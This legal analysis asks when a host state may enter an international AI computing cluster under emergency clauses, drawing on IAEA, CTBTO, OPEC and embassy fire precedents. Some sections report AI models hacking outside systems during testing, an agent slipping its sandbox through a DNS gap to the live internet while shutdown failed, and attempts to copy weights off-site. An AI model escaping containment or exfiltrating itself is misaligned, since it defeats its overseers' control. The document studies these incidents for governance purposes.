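The answers below assume three versions of an emergency clause. The narrow version presumes consent to entry in a "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action", as in the Claims Tribunal's agreement. The ordinary version replaces "disaster" with "emergency". The broad version, which combines two of the widest phrases in Dutch practice, allows officials to enter if they have reasonable cause to believe that any situation posing an immediate threat to life or property exists or is about to arise.

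The table covers only the kind of event, not whether officials must first ask the duty officer.

| Incident | Narrow clause | Ordinary clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coolant leak | Only a major flood | Only if staff cannot stop it | Usually |
| Strain on the power grid | No | Hardly ever | Only if disconnecting the site from outside fails |
| Cyberattack launched from the site | No | Only if it puts people in physical danger | Often, if cutting the cables outside is not enough |
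| Suspected loss of control of a model | No | Only if it puts people in physical danger and staff cannot stop it | If evidence points to a particular harm |
| Training run thought dangerous | No | No | Very rarely |
| Civil unrest outside | Only if it leads to a fire or similar disaster | Once the crowd endangers people inside | Once an attack on the site seems imminent |

A battery fire is easy to classify as an emergency because every version of the emergency entry provision mentions fire. It is harder to tell when the emergency is over. Lithium batteries can reignite hours after the flames have gone out, so firefighters may have good reason to stay in a hall that looks safe.

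A coolant leak threatens machines more than people. Each hall draws about 50 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so if the cooling fails, the chips have to shut down within minutes, long before a fire engine could arrive. By then the staff or the automatic controls have taken the prompt protective action, and only a repair remains. A narrow or ordinary clause should not cover such a leak unless water is spreading towards live electrical equipment and nobody can stop it. The broad clause covers it more readily because it also protects property. The host could therefore enter to save the organization's chips from water, which is a little perverse because the organization would much rather lose a few racks than have officials in the hall.

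Strain on the power grid can be an emergency, because a blackout can kill people in hospitals. A site that draws 150 megawatts is an obvious thing to switch off, but the host can do that from outside the fence, so the emergency does not require entry. The host's main problem may be its promise to supply electricity. Section 12(b) of the main IAEA agreement requires Austria to treat the agency's needs in a power cut as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies. If the cluster's agreement copied that sentence, the host could not simply cut off the cluster first, and it might be tempted to look for a reason to enter and reduce the load itself. It would be better to ask the duty officer to reduce it.

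The IAEA agreement has a separate rule for civil unrest. Austria must provide whatever police protection the boundary needs, and it must send police inside to keep order if the Director General asks. Officials can therefore protect the site from the street when a crowd is shouting at the fence, so they have no reason to presume consent to enter. If rioters break in and attack the staff, people are in physical danger and the ordinary clause applies. Under the broad clause, the police could enter a little earlier, when the fence is giving way.

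### A cyberattack launched from the site

AI models have attacked outside computers without anyone ordering an attack. The news report *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes how a model Meta was developing hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. The same summer, an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during internal cyber testing, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026).

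If something similar happened at the example cluster, the narrow clause would not cover it, since a hacked database has little in common with a fire. The ordinary clause is less clear. People commonly call a serious cyberattack an emergency, but the clause's mention of fire suggests that it means physical danger. An attack that disables a water treatment plant creates such danger, but one that copies customer records does not. The broad clause depends on the meaning of "property", which probably includes damaged computers and possibly lost data. The case for including stolen information that the owner still has is weak.

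The victims of an incident at an AI cluster will often be far away, perhaps in another country. The organization could argue that a clause about its premises covers only harm on the premises. That reading seems too narrow, because it would exclude poisonous smoke drifting from the site into a town. The clause should apply wherever the victims are if the danger comes from inside the premises and officials can end it only there.

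Host authorities can usually stop an attack coming from an AI cluster without entering the premises. The attack leaves through cables that cross the host's territory, and the host can disconnect them at the nearest exchange. This may well breach the host's promises about the organization's communications, but it is less intrusive than entry and stops the attack sooner.

### Suspected loss of control

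A developer loses control of a model when the model acts outside the limits its operators have set and they cannot reliably stop it. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 came close enough to this to be a useful test case. According to the company's account, reported in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an AI agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, the directory computers use to find one another on the internet, and reached the live internet, where it used a public chatbot.

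OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. But the system that should then have shut down the run failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. IANS reported that the pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more security testing.

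Suppose the same thing happens at the example cluster, and the host's cybersecurity agency notices odd traffic just as the monitoring raises its alarm. The agency has no case for entry under the narrow clause, and it has only a weak one under the ordinary clause because a model talking to a chatbot endangers nobody. That would change if the model started interfering with a hospital's systems and the staff could not stop it, since patients would then be in physical danger and a delay of minutes could harm them.

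The two sides would disagree mainly over the broad clause. The host would argue that a model that has got past one barrier and that the automatic shutdown has failed to stop could do serious harm at any moment. The organization would reply that this is true of any capable model with an internet connection, and that the clause requires an immediate threat, not a possible one. The organization seems right that internet access alone is not enough. Officials need some fact that points to a particular harm. Attempts to break into other computers would probably be enough. An attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside machine might be too, because if it succeeded, shutting down the cluster would no longer stop the model.

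Getting such facts is the harder part. OpenAI's breach took place on a Sunday and the news reports about it date from the following weekend, so a host that relied on public information would have learned of the danger six days after it had passed. The duty to notify at Seibersdorf therefore matters as much as the right to enter. Without that duty, the host either knows nothing or depends on its intelligence services, whose evidence the other owners may never see.

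Even people with full access may disagree about how to interpret an incident. The September agent had a search task and found a way to search the live web, which one engineer could call an escape and another an overeager attempt to do the job. Reading the model's own reasoning may not settle the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that such reasoning is not always an accurate account of a model's goals. The legal test does not depend on motive, so a model that is damaging a hospital's computers is equally an emergency whether the damage is deliberate or accidental.

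A host might borrow a test from industry. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools are to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run at once if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a host applied the same test, an alarm that nobody had cleared after half an hour would count as an emergency. But the rule suits a developer deciding whether to pause its own run, because a mistaken pause only wastes some computing time, whereas a mistaken entry puts one owner's officials among machines that belong to ten. "Reasonable cause" also requires officials to have grounds for believing there is a danger, so they could not enter merely because nobody had shown that the alarm was false.

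The pause suggests that there was no emergency. OpenAI had already stopped the affected run when it decided on the wider pause, which it said was needed because its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the internet. Stopping everything while engineers looked for other gaps was a precaution, and the company could take it because it still controlled its machines.

The Seibersdorf wording seems to fit loss of control best, because it depends on the organization's inability to cope. Outsiders can check separately whether a fire is dangerous and whether the staff are managing it. With a model, the loss of control is itself the alleged danger, so a host could use a failed shutdown to prove both the danger and the inability to cope. A tribunal should assess the two separately. During those two and a half hours, OpenAI's automatic shutdown had failed, and it is arguable whether the company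 was "unable" to control the run or merely slow. But nothing in the reports suggests a grave and imminent danger to people or property, so the Seibersdorf test would not have been met either way.

Entry must also be useful. If the model has already copied itself elsewhere, officials who enter the hall cannot bring it back. If it is still running only on the cluster, the host can cut the main power line from outside, so entry helps only if batteries or generators keep the chips running. The case for entry is therefore strongest when the model is doing serious harm or is about to, it has not yet left the site, the staff cannot stop it, and disconnecting the site has not worked. Most duty officers in that situation would urgently ask for help.

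### A training run thought dangerous

Sometimes the fear is about what a model will be able to do after training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A government might conclude that a run at the example cluster should also be put on hold, even if the owners had not.

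No ordinary reading of an emergency clause covers a dangerous training run. Large runs take weeks or months, so there is time to talk, and the danger usually lies in later use of the model. The broad clause does not cover it either, because a threat that depends on finishing the run and then misusing the result is not "immediate". The only plausible exception is a run that is about to give a model abilities it could use at once, on a network known to leak. The host would then be justifying entry by the leak as much as by the training.

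ITER's hold points deal with this kind of worry better. A regulator that doubts a step asks for evidence beforehand, and the operator waits. The comparison is imperfect because a weld is irreversible, whereas a developer can delete a trained model if nobody has copied it. A hold point also gives the host a veto over work that nine other states have paid for, but it leaves the chips and the weights in place.

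### National definitions and powers

Governments have started to define AI emergencies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the term "critical safety incident". This includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law requires developers to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it gives the state no power to stop the model.

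The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. Its definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems covers deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, as well as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In the United States, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The federal government had already cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June, without such a law.

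These definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws such as the AI Act, and the document says that the company's older safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

If the host of the example cluster passed a law declaring that any advanced model with unauthorized internet access is a national emergency, that law would not make the situation an "emergency" under the headquarters agreement. The word has the meaning that both parties gave it, and a state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Otherwise the host could widen its right of entry by passing new laws.

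The host's law is still some evidence of what the parties meant if it existed when they signed and both knew of it. Definitions that many countries share carry more weight, especially if the other owners have adopted them too, because they may show that the ordinary meaning of the word has changed. In 2009 the World Court accepted that a general term in an 1858 treaty about navigation on the San Juan River could take on a wider meaning over time.

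The organization would answer that these laws were written for other purposes, to determine when a developer must file a report or when a regulator may step in. A breach of discrimination law counts as a "serious incident" in the EU, for example, but nobody would treat it as grounds for forced entry. California's 15-day reporting deadline also suggests that its legislators were not thinking mainly of rescue. The organization has the better argument unless the host's definition requires an immediate physical danger. In that case the host would have little need for the definition, because the danger would probably count as an emergency anyway.

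National law could still apply to the cluster if the headquarters agreement obliged the organization to observe the host's law on AI safety, as ITER must observe French law on nuclear safety. The host's definition would then bind the organization, presumably along with later amendments. Officials would still need a separate provision to enter, but with a power like France's they could order the cluster stopped. At Seibersdorf, a change in Austrian law alters the agreed safeguards only when the two sides amend a technical agreement. This is slower, but it lets the owners object before a new law changes how they must run their machines.

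## What officials may do once inside

Suppose a battery catches fire in one of the example cluster's halls, and a fire crew enters, followed by two police officers. The emergency clause makes the crew's entry lawful, but other articles of the headquarters agreement limit what anyone may touch, copy or take away.

Section 16(a) of the CTBTO agreement requires consent before officials enter "to perform any duties therein", but lets them presume "such permission" in a fire. The commission has a stronger argument for limiting this presumed permission to dealing with the emergency than Austria would have for extending it to any duties, including ordinary police work. Under the same sentence, officials enter on conditions that the Executive Secretary approves. If nobody has asked the Executive Secretary, the only condition anyone can fairly assume is that officials deal only with the emergency.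 The next three paragraphs also protect property and archives and restrict the service of legal process, and none of them contains a presumption.

### The rules that stay in force

Section 20 of the IAEA agreement protects the agency's property from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference". It makes more sense to read "interference" in light of the words before it, as an official act that takes, uses or burdens property for the host's own ends. A literal reading would let firefighters into a burning hall but forbid them to spray water on the racks. In *Inviolability in the digital era*, Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) also argue that this protection, though treaties call it an immunity, is a form of inviolability, which includes a duty to protect the property. Using water that ruins some chips to save the rest of the hall is consistent with that duty.

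The UN interprets the same words strictly when officials are not carrying out a rescue. According to the UN Secretariat's 1967 study, opening the boot of a UN car or checking the contents of a sack of UN food without authorization is a search. In the UN's view, officials should accept the organization's own statement of what is inside. In 1952 the UN objected when a government refused one of its planes clearance to take off, although nobody had seized the plane. These are one side's views, but they suggest how an organization would react if a police officer looked through cabinets while the crew dealt with the battery.

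Officials need separate permission to serve legal process, such as a summons or a court order. The IAEA and CTBTO agreements require only "consent" for entry but "express consent" for legal process, so officials cannot rely on presumed consent to serve it. Seizing private property also requires express consent, which would protect a contractor's laptop or chips that a company had installed in the hall. When process servers left papers on the floor of UN premises, the UN returned the papers.

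The UN made one notable exception in December 1949, when the Secretary-General agreed that creditors could serve legal process on accounts at a Chemical Bank branch inside the headquarters. He excluded the accounts of the UN, governments and people with immunity, and kept the right to withdraw his consent. The UN later asked the bank to accept such papers at an office elsewhere. A computing cluster that rented time to companies could face similar demands from those companies' creditors, and a fire would be a bad time to deal with them.

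The host must also protect the organization from losing its premises. Section 2(c) of the IAEA agreement obliges Austria to take "whatever action may be necessary" to ensure that the agency does not lose any part of its seat without its express consent. Austria must therefore neither take the building itself nor let a city council or creditor take it. The CTBTO agreement contains the same duty, even though Austria still owns the commission's area and charges a rent of one schilling a year. A host under such an agreement therefore can't use its ownership of the land to take back part of the premises.

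This duty covers only the seat, meaning land and buildings. If Austria removed the agency's computers, it would breach Section 20 but perhaps not Section 2(c). Section 3 of the UN's agreement with the United States refers instead to the UN's property in the headquarters district, which could include computers. The United States might reply that the rest of the section is about rival claims to the land.

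### Model weights, logs and training data

Archives have the strongest protection because they are inviolable wherever they are. Section 1(n) of the IAEA agreement, drafted in 1957, defines archives to include records, documents, films and sound recordings "belonging to or held by" the agency. A computing cluster's logs are records in the ordinary sense. Training data consists largely of documents, pictures and recordings, and it qualifies even if someone else owns the copyright, because the agency only has to hold it.

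Model weights fit less easily into the definition of archives. Nobody can look anything up in them, and a host could argue that a trained model is a tool rather than a record. The organization could answer that the word "includes" leaves the list open, that the weights are stored information, and that the rule exists to keep such information confidential. The UN has long held that inviolability covers the information in its archives as well as the paper. In 1954, an appeals court in the United States, the UN's host country, came close to that view when it reversed the conviction of a former UN employee who had refused to tell a Senate subcommittee whether anyone in the State Department had helped her get her job. The court relied on the UN Charter and the staff rules to hold that her answer was privileged so far as it came from UN files.

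The weights might also be property. Section 1(p) covers all property "including funds and other assets", so it plainly covers the chips. Raab-Gray and Marelli describe a disagreement about whether intangible things count. Reinisch and Burci suggest that "property and assets" means objects and rights of economic value that somebody can own under local law. That could exclude weights in a country whose law grants no intellectual property in numbers computed by a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias would also include what an organization controls. Raab-Gray and Marelli prefer this wider test. Both work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which benefits from it, but their reasoning is sound because an organization can grant, refuse and withdraw access to data whether or not anyone owns it.

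Whether the weights are classed as property or archives matters most when an official copies them. If they are only property, the host can argue that it has confiscated nothing, because the original is still on the cluster. The organization then has to show that copying is "interference". If the weights are archives, copying them without consent defeats the confidentiality that the rule protects. The organization should argue that they are both, as a server full of files can be.

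Luxembourg has removed most of this doubt for the ICRC. The committee began as a private Swiss association, but its 2022 agreement with Luxembourg gives it the status of an intergovernmental organization. The agreement, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), defines software, stored data, servers and racks as assets. Article 6 treats all of them as archives and forbids interference "by cyber means". Model weights would fall within these definitions whether they are classed as data or as software.

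The agreement also has an emergency clause for the ICRC's rented data centre, worded almost the same as the one in the treaty on Estonia's data embassy, reproduced in *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022). Officials may presume they have approval to enter in a fire, or in another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. In both texts, this presumption does not qualify the ban on search and requisition, which is in a separate paragraph. The article on the ICRC's other premises contains no such presumption.

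Raab-Gray and Marelli explain the clause by noting that a data centre usually holds many customers' servers and that ICRC staff may not be there to deal with a fire. Neither reason applies well to the example cluster, where one organization owns all the machines and a duty officer is always present.

An organization may keep a spare copy of its weights with a commercial cloud provider. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that servers set aside for one organization could make that part of the data centre its premises, but that shared servers probably would not. If the servers were shared, police could therefore enter the provider's building under ordinary local law. The files would still be archives, provided the organization kept enough control to open, change, delete or transfer them.

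The protection should also continue after the weights are stolen. The control test comes from Buchan and Tsagourias's reading of *Bancoult*, a British case in which Lord Sumption considered documents that had passed to others. A host might use that test to claim that an organization no longer controlled weights that had leaked. But in the Tehran hostages case, the World Court found Iran in continuing breach of the rule on embassy archives while militants held the embassy's papers. A host that copied the weights during a fire would likewise remain in breach for as long as it kept the copy, though a judgment could not undo what its engineers had learned.

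### Seven acts at the example cluster

The table covers a case in which officials have entered under an ordinary emergency clause because of a battery fire, and the agreement otherwise follows the Vienna texts. The last column applies if nobody has given express consent.

| Act | While the danger lasts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting the fire | Permitted | No longer needed |
| Cutting power | Permitted where safety requires it | Forbidden |
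| Removing a burning rack | Permitted, to a safe place nearby | Forbidden to keep it |
| Copying logs as evidence | Forbidden; reading them to find the danger is permitted | Forbidden |
| Sealing a hall | Permitted if the hall is unsafe | Doubtful at first, then forbidden |
| Keeping guards inside | Doubtful | Forbidden |
| Running the machines | Forbidden, except to shut them down safely | Forbidden |

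Firefighters may break doors, lift floor panels and spray water on equipment, even if this could ruin it. They may also cut the power to a hall where live cables could kill someone. They must have a reason to cut power to all three halls when only one is burning, such as smoke spreading through shared ducts. Once the danger has passed, the owners decide when to restart, and a host that keeps the power off is interfering with their property.

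Firefighters do not confiscate a burning equipment rack by moving it to the yard and leaving it with the duty officer, but police seize it if they drive it to a laboratory. Section 20 of the IAEA agreement protects property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", so the rack remains protected outside the premises. Section 16(b) of the CTBTO agreement protects the seat and the property "thereon", so Austria might argue that a rack outside the fence has lost its protection from requisition. The commission could rely on Section 24, which protects its property everywhere from legal process. The UN interprets "legal process" to include executive and administrative measures as well as court orders. Any drives in the rack may also be archives.

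Logs are more difficult because officials may want them either for protection or as evidence. A firefighter who reads a battery monitor to find which cabinet is overheating is taking protective action. So is an engineer who reads a model's activity log to find which outside system it is attacking, if the incident is serious enough to justify entry. A detective who copies the same log for a prosecution is collecting evidence. The Secretary-General made a similar distinction between relief and investigation in his 1949 letter about the UN's building site.

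In *World Bank v. Wallace* (2016), the World Bank had given Canadian police information about suspected bribery, and the accused wanted further documents from its investigators. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the bank's archives were inviolable and that sharing some documents had not waived the protection for the rest. In a commentary on the case, Kaiser places some of the responsibility on organizations, whose own choices can limit the conflict between confidentiality and cooperation. She also expects national authorities to acknowledge and respect the privilege.

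An organization can cooperate with officials without opening its files. In 1956 American officials wanted to know whether a woman claiming unemployment benefit had been working for the UN at the time. The UN refused to hand over her personnel file but offered its record of her employment and brief testimony to explain it. In the same way, the owners of a computing cluster could give fire investigators the battery readings for the hour before the fire without disclosing anything about the models.

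Sealing a hall is reasonable while its ceiling might fall or batteries inside might reignite. The seal becomes harder to defend as the hours pass, especially if the police hold the only key. The UN protested over its sealed radio station in 1954, though that case did not involve a rescue. A prolonged seal could dispossess the organization of part of its seat. The host would answer that a temporary closure for safety is not dispossession. That answer is credible if the organization's duty officer can go in with an escort and see the damage, but much less so if nobody from the organization may enter.

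It is doubtful that the host may post guards inside even during the fire, because the agreements already cover policing. The host polices the boundary, and police keep order inside if the head of the organization asks. A firefighter who stays to watch a smouldering battery is still taking protective action, but an armed officer posted beside undamaged racks is not. The host could also break the agreement if its guards at the gate turned back lorries taking chips to another member state. The CTBTO agreement lets the commission export equipment without restriction, and the IAEA agreement exempts articles for official use from export prohibitions.

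Running the machines for the host's own purposes is requisition, which both agreements expressly forbid. A crew may have to operate the controls to shut down a hall safely, but officials never need to start a training run to deal with a fire.

### What firefighters do in a data centre

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire on the fifth floor of a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were preparing to move batteries away from the servers. The fire spread through 384 battery packs and took about 22 hours to put out. At first, firefighters were reluctant to use much water because it could ruin the servers. They carried burnt batteries outside and put them in tanks of water to stop them from reigniting.

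The fire directly damaged 96 government systems, but 647 went down, most of them because operators switched them off when the cooling failed and the servers were overheating. Civil servants also lost 858 terabytes of files from an online storage service that had no outside backup.

The genuine rescue in Daejeon involved several of the acts in the table. The power went off in areas the flames had not reached, firefighters carried equipment out of the building, and outsiders in breathing masks worked among the servers for most of a day. For at least the first few hours, a similar fire at the example cluster would look much the same to the duty officer whether or not the host had other motives.

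Six days after the fire began, South Korean police searched the centre for evidence. They could do this because the building belonged to their own state. At the example cluster, the same search would need the organization's consent, no matter how good the reasons to investigate.

### What physical access gives a host

Even a brief visit can endanger secrets, because a pocket-sized drive can hold a large model's weights. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A stolen drive is useless if the thief cannot read it, so much depends on the cluster's technical protections. But someone who can handle a machine unobserved can try attacks that are impossible over the internet. Even without taking anything, a knowledgeable visitor could learn the site's layout and where its most sensitive systems are.

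The owners might also be unable to trust their hardware afterwards, because somebody could have altered or added a component in a way that is hard to detect. If the chips stand 72 to a rack, as in some of Nvidia's systems, the cluster has about 1,400 racks. At two hours a rack, ten technicians would need seven weeks to inspect them all, and they might still miss something. An honest host also benefits from letting the duty officer follow and film the crew, because otherwise it cannot show that its officials left the machines alone.

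The host could not credibly describe removing the whole cluster as moving burning equipment into the yard. A full rack of that type weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the racks together weigh nearly 2,000 tonnes, or about eighty lorry loads.

Officials also cannot simply use the machines where they are. They need credentials to start work on the cluster, and the organization can revoke those from another country if it still has a connection. They also need people who understand the cluster's network, software and cooling. The host might pressure some of its own citizens on the staff to help, or it might erase the systems and install its own software. Replacing the software could take weeks or months, perhaps with the manufacturer's help, and would leave the host with the chips but not necessarily the owners' models. Electricity is the easiest need to meet, because the host probably supplies the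 150 megawatts already.

### Stopping, stealing and using

Once inside, officials can stop the cluster very easily, but they rarely need to enter to do so, since the host can cut the power from outside and wait for the backup supply to run down. An emergency clause therefore adds little to a host's power to stop a training run. Stopping a run does limited lasting harm if the owners have saved recent copies of their work, although idle chips lose value every month.

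To use the cluster, the host would have to hold the halls, find credentials or replace the software, and keep skilled people there for weeks. In that time, the other nine owners would notice that they had lost access. By then the host would be requisitioning property and dispossessing the organization of its seat, and it could not plausibly describe either as fighting a fire. The emergency entry clause might get its officials inside on the first day, but a government willing to do all this could probably have forced its way in without the clause.

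Emergency entry would be most useful to the host for stealing a model. Copying one can take minutes and doesn't require officials to occupy the premises afterward, and a real fire would give them a plausible reason to be inside. They could leave as soon as the duty officer asked them to, with the power back on and every rack in its place. The nine other owners might never learn that a model had been copied, whereas they would notice a takeover within hours.

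## Telling a real emergency from a pretext

American diplomats believe that Soviet intelligence officers used fires at the US embassy in Moscow in 1977 and 1991 to steal from it. Some Soviet missions abroad feared the same thing, so they kept firefighters out and lost their buildings.

Embassies, consulates and international organizations each have different rules on entry. Firefighters need actual consent to enter a burning embassy, but they can usually presume it at a consulate. Because of these differences, cases about embassies and consulates are a poor guide to what an international organization's emergency clause means. They are still good evidence of how people behave at the gate and of what host authorities can do inside a burning building.

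### The fires at the American embassy in Moscow

The first fire started on the eighth floor late on 26 August 1977, probably because of a kettle or overloaded wiring. The embassy itself called the Moscow fire department. ADST (2014), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, quotes James Schumaker and William Andreas Brown, two diplomats who were there.

The decision to consent belonged to the ambassador, Malcolm Toon, who let the firefighters into some floors but not the upper ones, where the embassy had its most sensitive equipment. When the Soviet commander asked to enter the attic, Toon first answered, "Let it burn." Brown recalls that a senior fire officer kept coming back and finally warned that he could no longer vouch for the structure unless his men could go everywhere. Toon then agreed. The warning may have been honest, because half the roof collapsed before dawn, according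 to *Devastating blaze sweeps through Moscow embassy*, a press report in Papers Past.

Both diplomats are sure some of the "firemen" came from the KGB, but they disagree about how closely anyone watched them. In Brown's account, Toon ordered the last Marine guards out, and the intruders opened safes and took sensitive files. Schumaker remembers military officers escorting the crews upstairs and staying on the tenth floor to guard the safes. He thinks the first crews, poorly trained young men with leaky hoses, were genuine and the KGB arrived later. Soon after the fire, Toon said Soviet personnel might have entered unmonitored, but he knew of no loss of secrets. Some Americans suspected the KGB of starting the fire, but ADST describes that theory as disproved.

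When the building caught fire again in 1988, Marines escorted the Soviet firefighters in, according to Los Angeles Times' *150 Forced to Flee Blaze at U.S. Embassy in Moscow*. They did so again on 28 March 1991, after sparks from a welder's torch started a much larger fire. Los Angeles Times' *Fire Puts U.S. Moscow Embassy Out of Business* (1991) reports that more than 200 people fled. The escort ended after about half an hour, when the Marines' breathing equipment ran out. The firefighters could then move freely through the building for about two hours, according to State Department findings reported in Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Firefighters Stole U.S. Documents at Embassy*.

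Lawson, who ran the embassy's communications office, writes that security staff saw three suspected KGB "firemen" leave the building. They avoided a checkpoint and drove off in a taxi waiting round the corner. A month after the fire, the White House said it had to treat the building as compromised until it finished a security assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *KGB Snooped During Embassy Fire, U.S. Says* (1991) also repeats a Washington Times story that four KGB officers had taken secure telephones and communications equipment. The State Department, however, found no evidence that anyone had stolen secure communications equipment. It found that somebody had taken computer disks, mostly unclassified, from open offices, but that nobody had broken into the locked areas. The American ambassador protested to the Soviet foreign ministry, and the State Department publicly thanked the firefighters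 who had risked their lives.

All these accounts come from the American side, and they conflict over what the KGB got. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the waiting taxi.

Locks seem to have protected the embassy better than escorts did. Lawson and a colleague stayed behind to secure the communications vault while everyone else left. They then had to find their way out through thick smoke, opened an emergency exit and found flames, and climbed back up two flights of stairs to reach the front door. Staff at an AI cluster would face the same risk if they had to secure the weights by hand during a fire.

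### Missions that kept firefighters out

On New Year's Day 1956, a short circuit started a fire in the communications room of the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. Embassies were already inviolable under customary law, five years before the diplomatic convention. The Historical Society of Ottawa's *The Soviet Embassy Fire* reports that the diplomats fought the fire themselves for half an hour before anyone raised the alarm. When firefighters came through the front door, embassy staff claimed immunity and stopped them, and a Soviet official struck the fire chief. The crews had to fight the fire from outside while diplomats ran in and out with filing cabinets. Nobody died, but the building was a total loss. The neighbours' houses survived largely because the wind was blowing towards the river.

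The Soviets blamed slow firefighters and poor water pressure. Ottawa's mayor, Charlotte Whitton, asked the federal government to give firefighters free access to embassies, but the government declined because Canadian diplomats abroad relied on the same privileges. Other embassies in Ottawa were also wary of a change, although several said they would have let the firefighters in. Canada's delegate to the 1961 conference worried about a fire in a city block but proposed no exception, and may well have had this episode in mind.

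The Soviets had reason to fear the host. The fire itself had given the host very little, but while builders were putting up a new embassy on the site, Canadian and British counter-intelligence officers apparently hid microphones in its windows. The owners of a cluster would face a similar risk after a fire, when they needed local electricians, new cabling and replacement parts in a hurry.

The Soviet consulate in Montreal burned in January 1987. Canada could not simply rely on the consular convention's presumption of consent, because the Soviet Union did not join that convention until 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Delay Firemen, and Montreal Consulate Burns* reports that neighbours raised the alarm while Soviet officials fought the fire with garden hoses and buckets of snow. Guards kept the firefighters out for 15 minutes, then let them in under escort but closed off some rooms. The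 district fire chief, Yvon Bineau, withdrew his men after 50 minutes, and the fire gutted the building. He thought the fire would probably have stayed small if they had got in 15 or 20 minutes earlier.

In July 2020, after the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, neighbours reported people burning documents in the courtyard. The staff refused to let firefighters or police in. The fire department told KHOU 11 that it would not enter without consent unless there was a threat to health and safety, and officials said there was none. The fire was soon out. Missions often burn papers when a host makes them close at short notice, and American missions do it too (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020).

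Burning paper in a courtyard does not usually require prompt protective action, so the consular convention's presumption of consent probably did not apply. Anyone advising the fire department would also have had to read the separate consular convention that the United States and China signed in 1980. The city could easily have used the smoke as an excuse to enter a mission that was visibly destroying secrets, but it did not. Three days later, after the deadline for closure had passed, American officials forced a door and entered over China's protests. By then the United States no longer regarded the building as a consulate, so it did not need a fire to justify going in.

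In Ottawa and Montreal, Soviet staff who were suspicious of the firefighters protected their papers but lost the building. At the example cluster, each hall holds about 33,000 chips, worth roughly a billion dollars at 30,000 dollars a chip. A duty officer who wrongly suspects the fire brigade could lose all of them while arguing at the gate. The owners can insure and replace chips, but they cannot recover a model once it has been copied. How long the duty officer can reasonably hesitate therefore depends on whether the weights are readable when the firefighters come in.

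### The siege of OPEC

When OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, was attacked, its headquarters agreement with Austria, the host state, contained an emergency clause. The agreement had been in force since June 1974, according to BMEIA's *Protokoll zur Änderung des OPEC-Amtssitzabkommens* (2023), a foreign ministry document. The German text of Article 5(1), as quoted in the Austrian Constitutional Court's *TE Vfgh Erkenntnis 2022/9/29 SV1/2021* (2022), lets officials presume the Secretary General's consent to entry in a fire or another disaster that requires immediate protective measures, without first trying to reach the Secretary General.

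On 21 December 1975, six attackers stormed a meeting of OPEC oil ministers in Vienna. They killed three people and took 62 hostages, according to the Austrian Interior Ministry's magazine. Three emergency calls came from the building. One was from an Austrian police officer on duty inside, who could hardly consent to entry on OPEC's behalf.

Eight police officers arrived within minutes, and three of them went up to the first floor. The attackers fired at them and threw a grenade. One officer, Kurt Leopolder, forced his way into the corridor, where an attacker shot and badly wounded him. When the police learned that there were hostages, they stopped shooting, withdrew to the stairwell, and did not attack again.

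Chancellor Bruno Kreisky explained the legal position to parliament a month later, in a speech printed in the *Stenographisches Protokoll, 16. Sitzung des Nationalrates der Republik Österreich* (Austrian Parliament, 1976). He said that officials may presume consent only in a disaster that requires immediate protective measures. One could treat the attack as such a disaster, he said, but the government still had to respect OPEC's privileged position throughout. The Secretary General was a hostage and could not act, so the government immediately contacted the diplomats of OPEC's member states. It kept them informed through the night and obtained their agreement before it let the attackers fly to Algiers with some of the hostages.

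Kreisky read "disaster" broadly, since an armed attack does not much resemble a fire or a flood. But the attackers had grenades and had wired the room with explosives, so the danger was certainly physical. His reading also helped Austria justify what it had already done, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. OPEC does not seem to have lost confidence in the clause. In 2022 Austria's constitutional court struck down the article that contained it, because OPEC's staff had no proper way to bring employment disputes. When Austria and OPEC rewrote the article in 2024, they again let Austria assume consent "in case of fire and other disaster requiring prompt protective action", according to the English text in the Austrian Parliament's *Protocol Between the Republic of Austria and OPEC*. OPEC could have asked for narrower wording if it thought Austria had abused the old clause.

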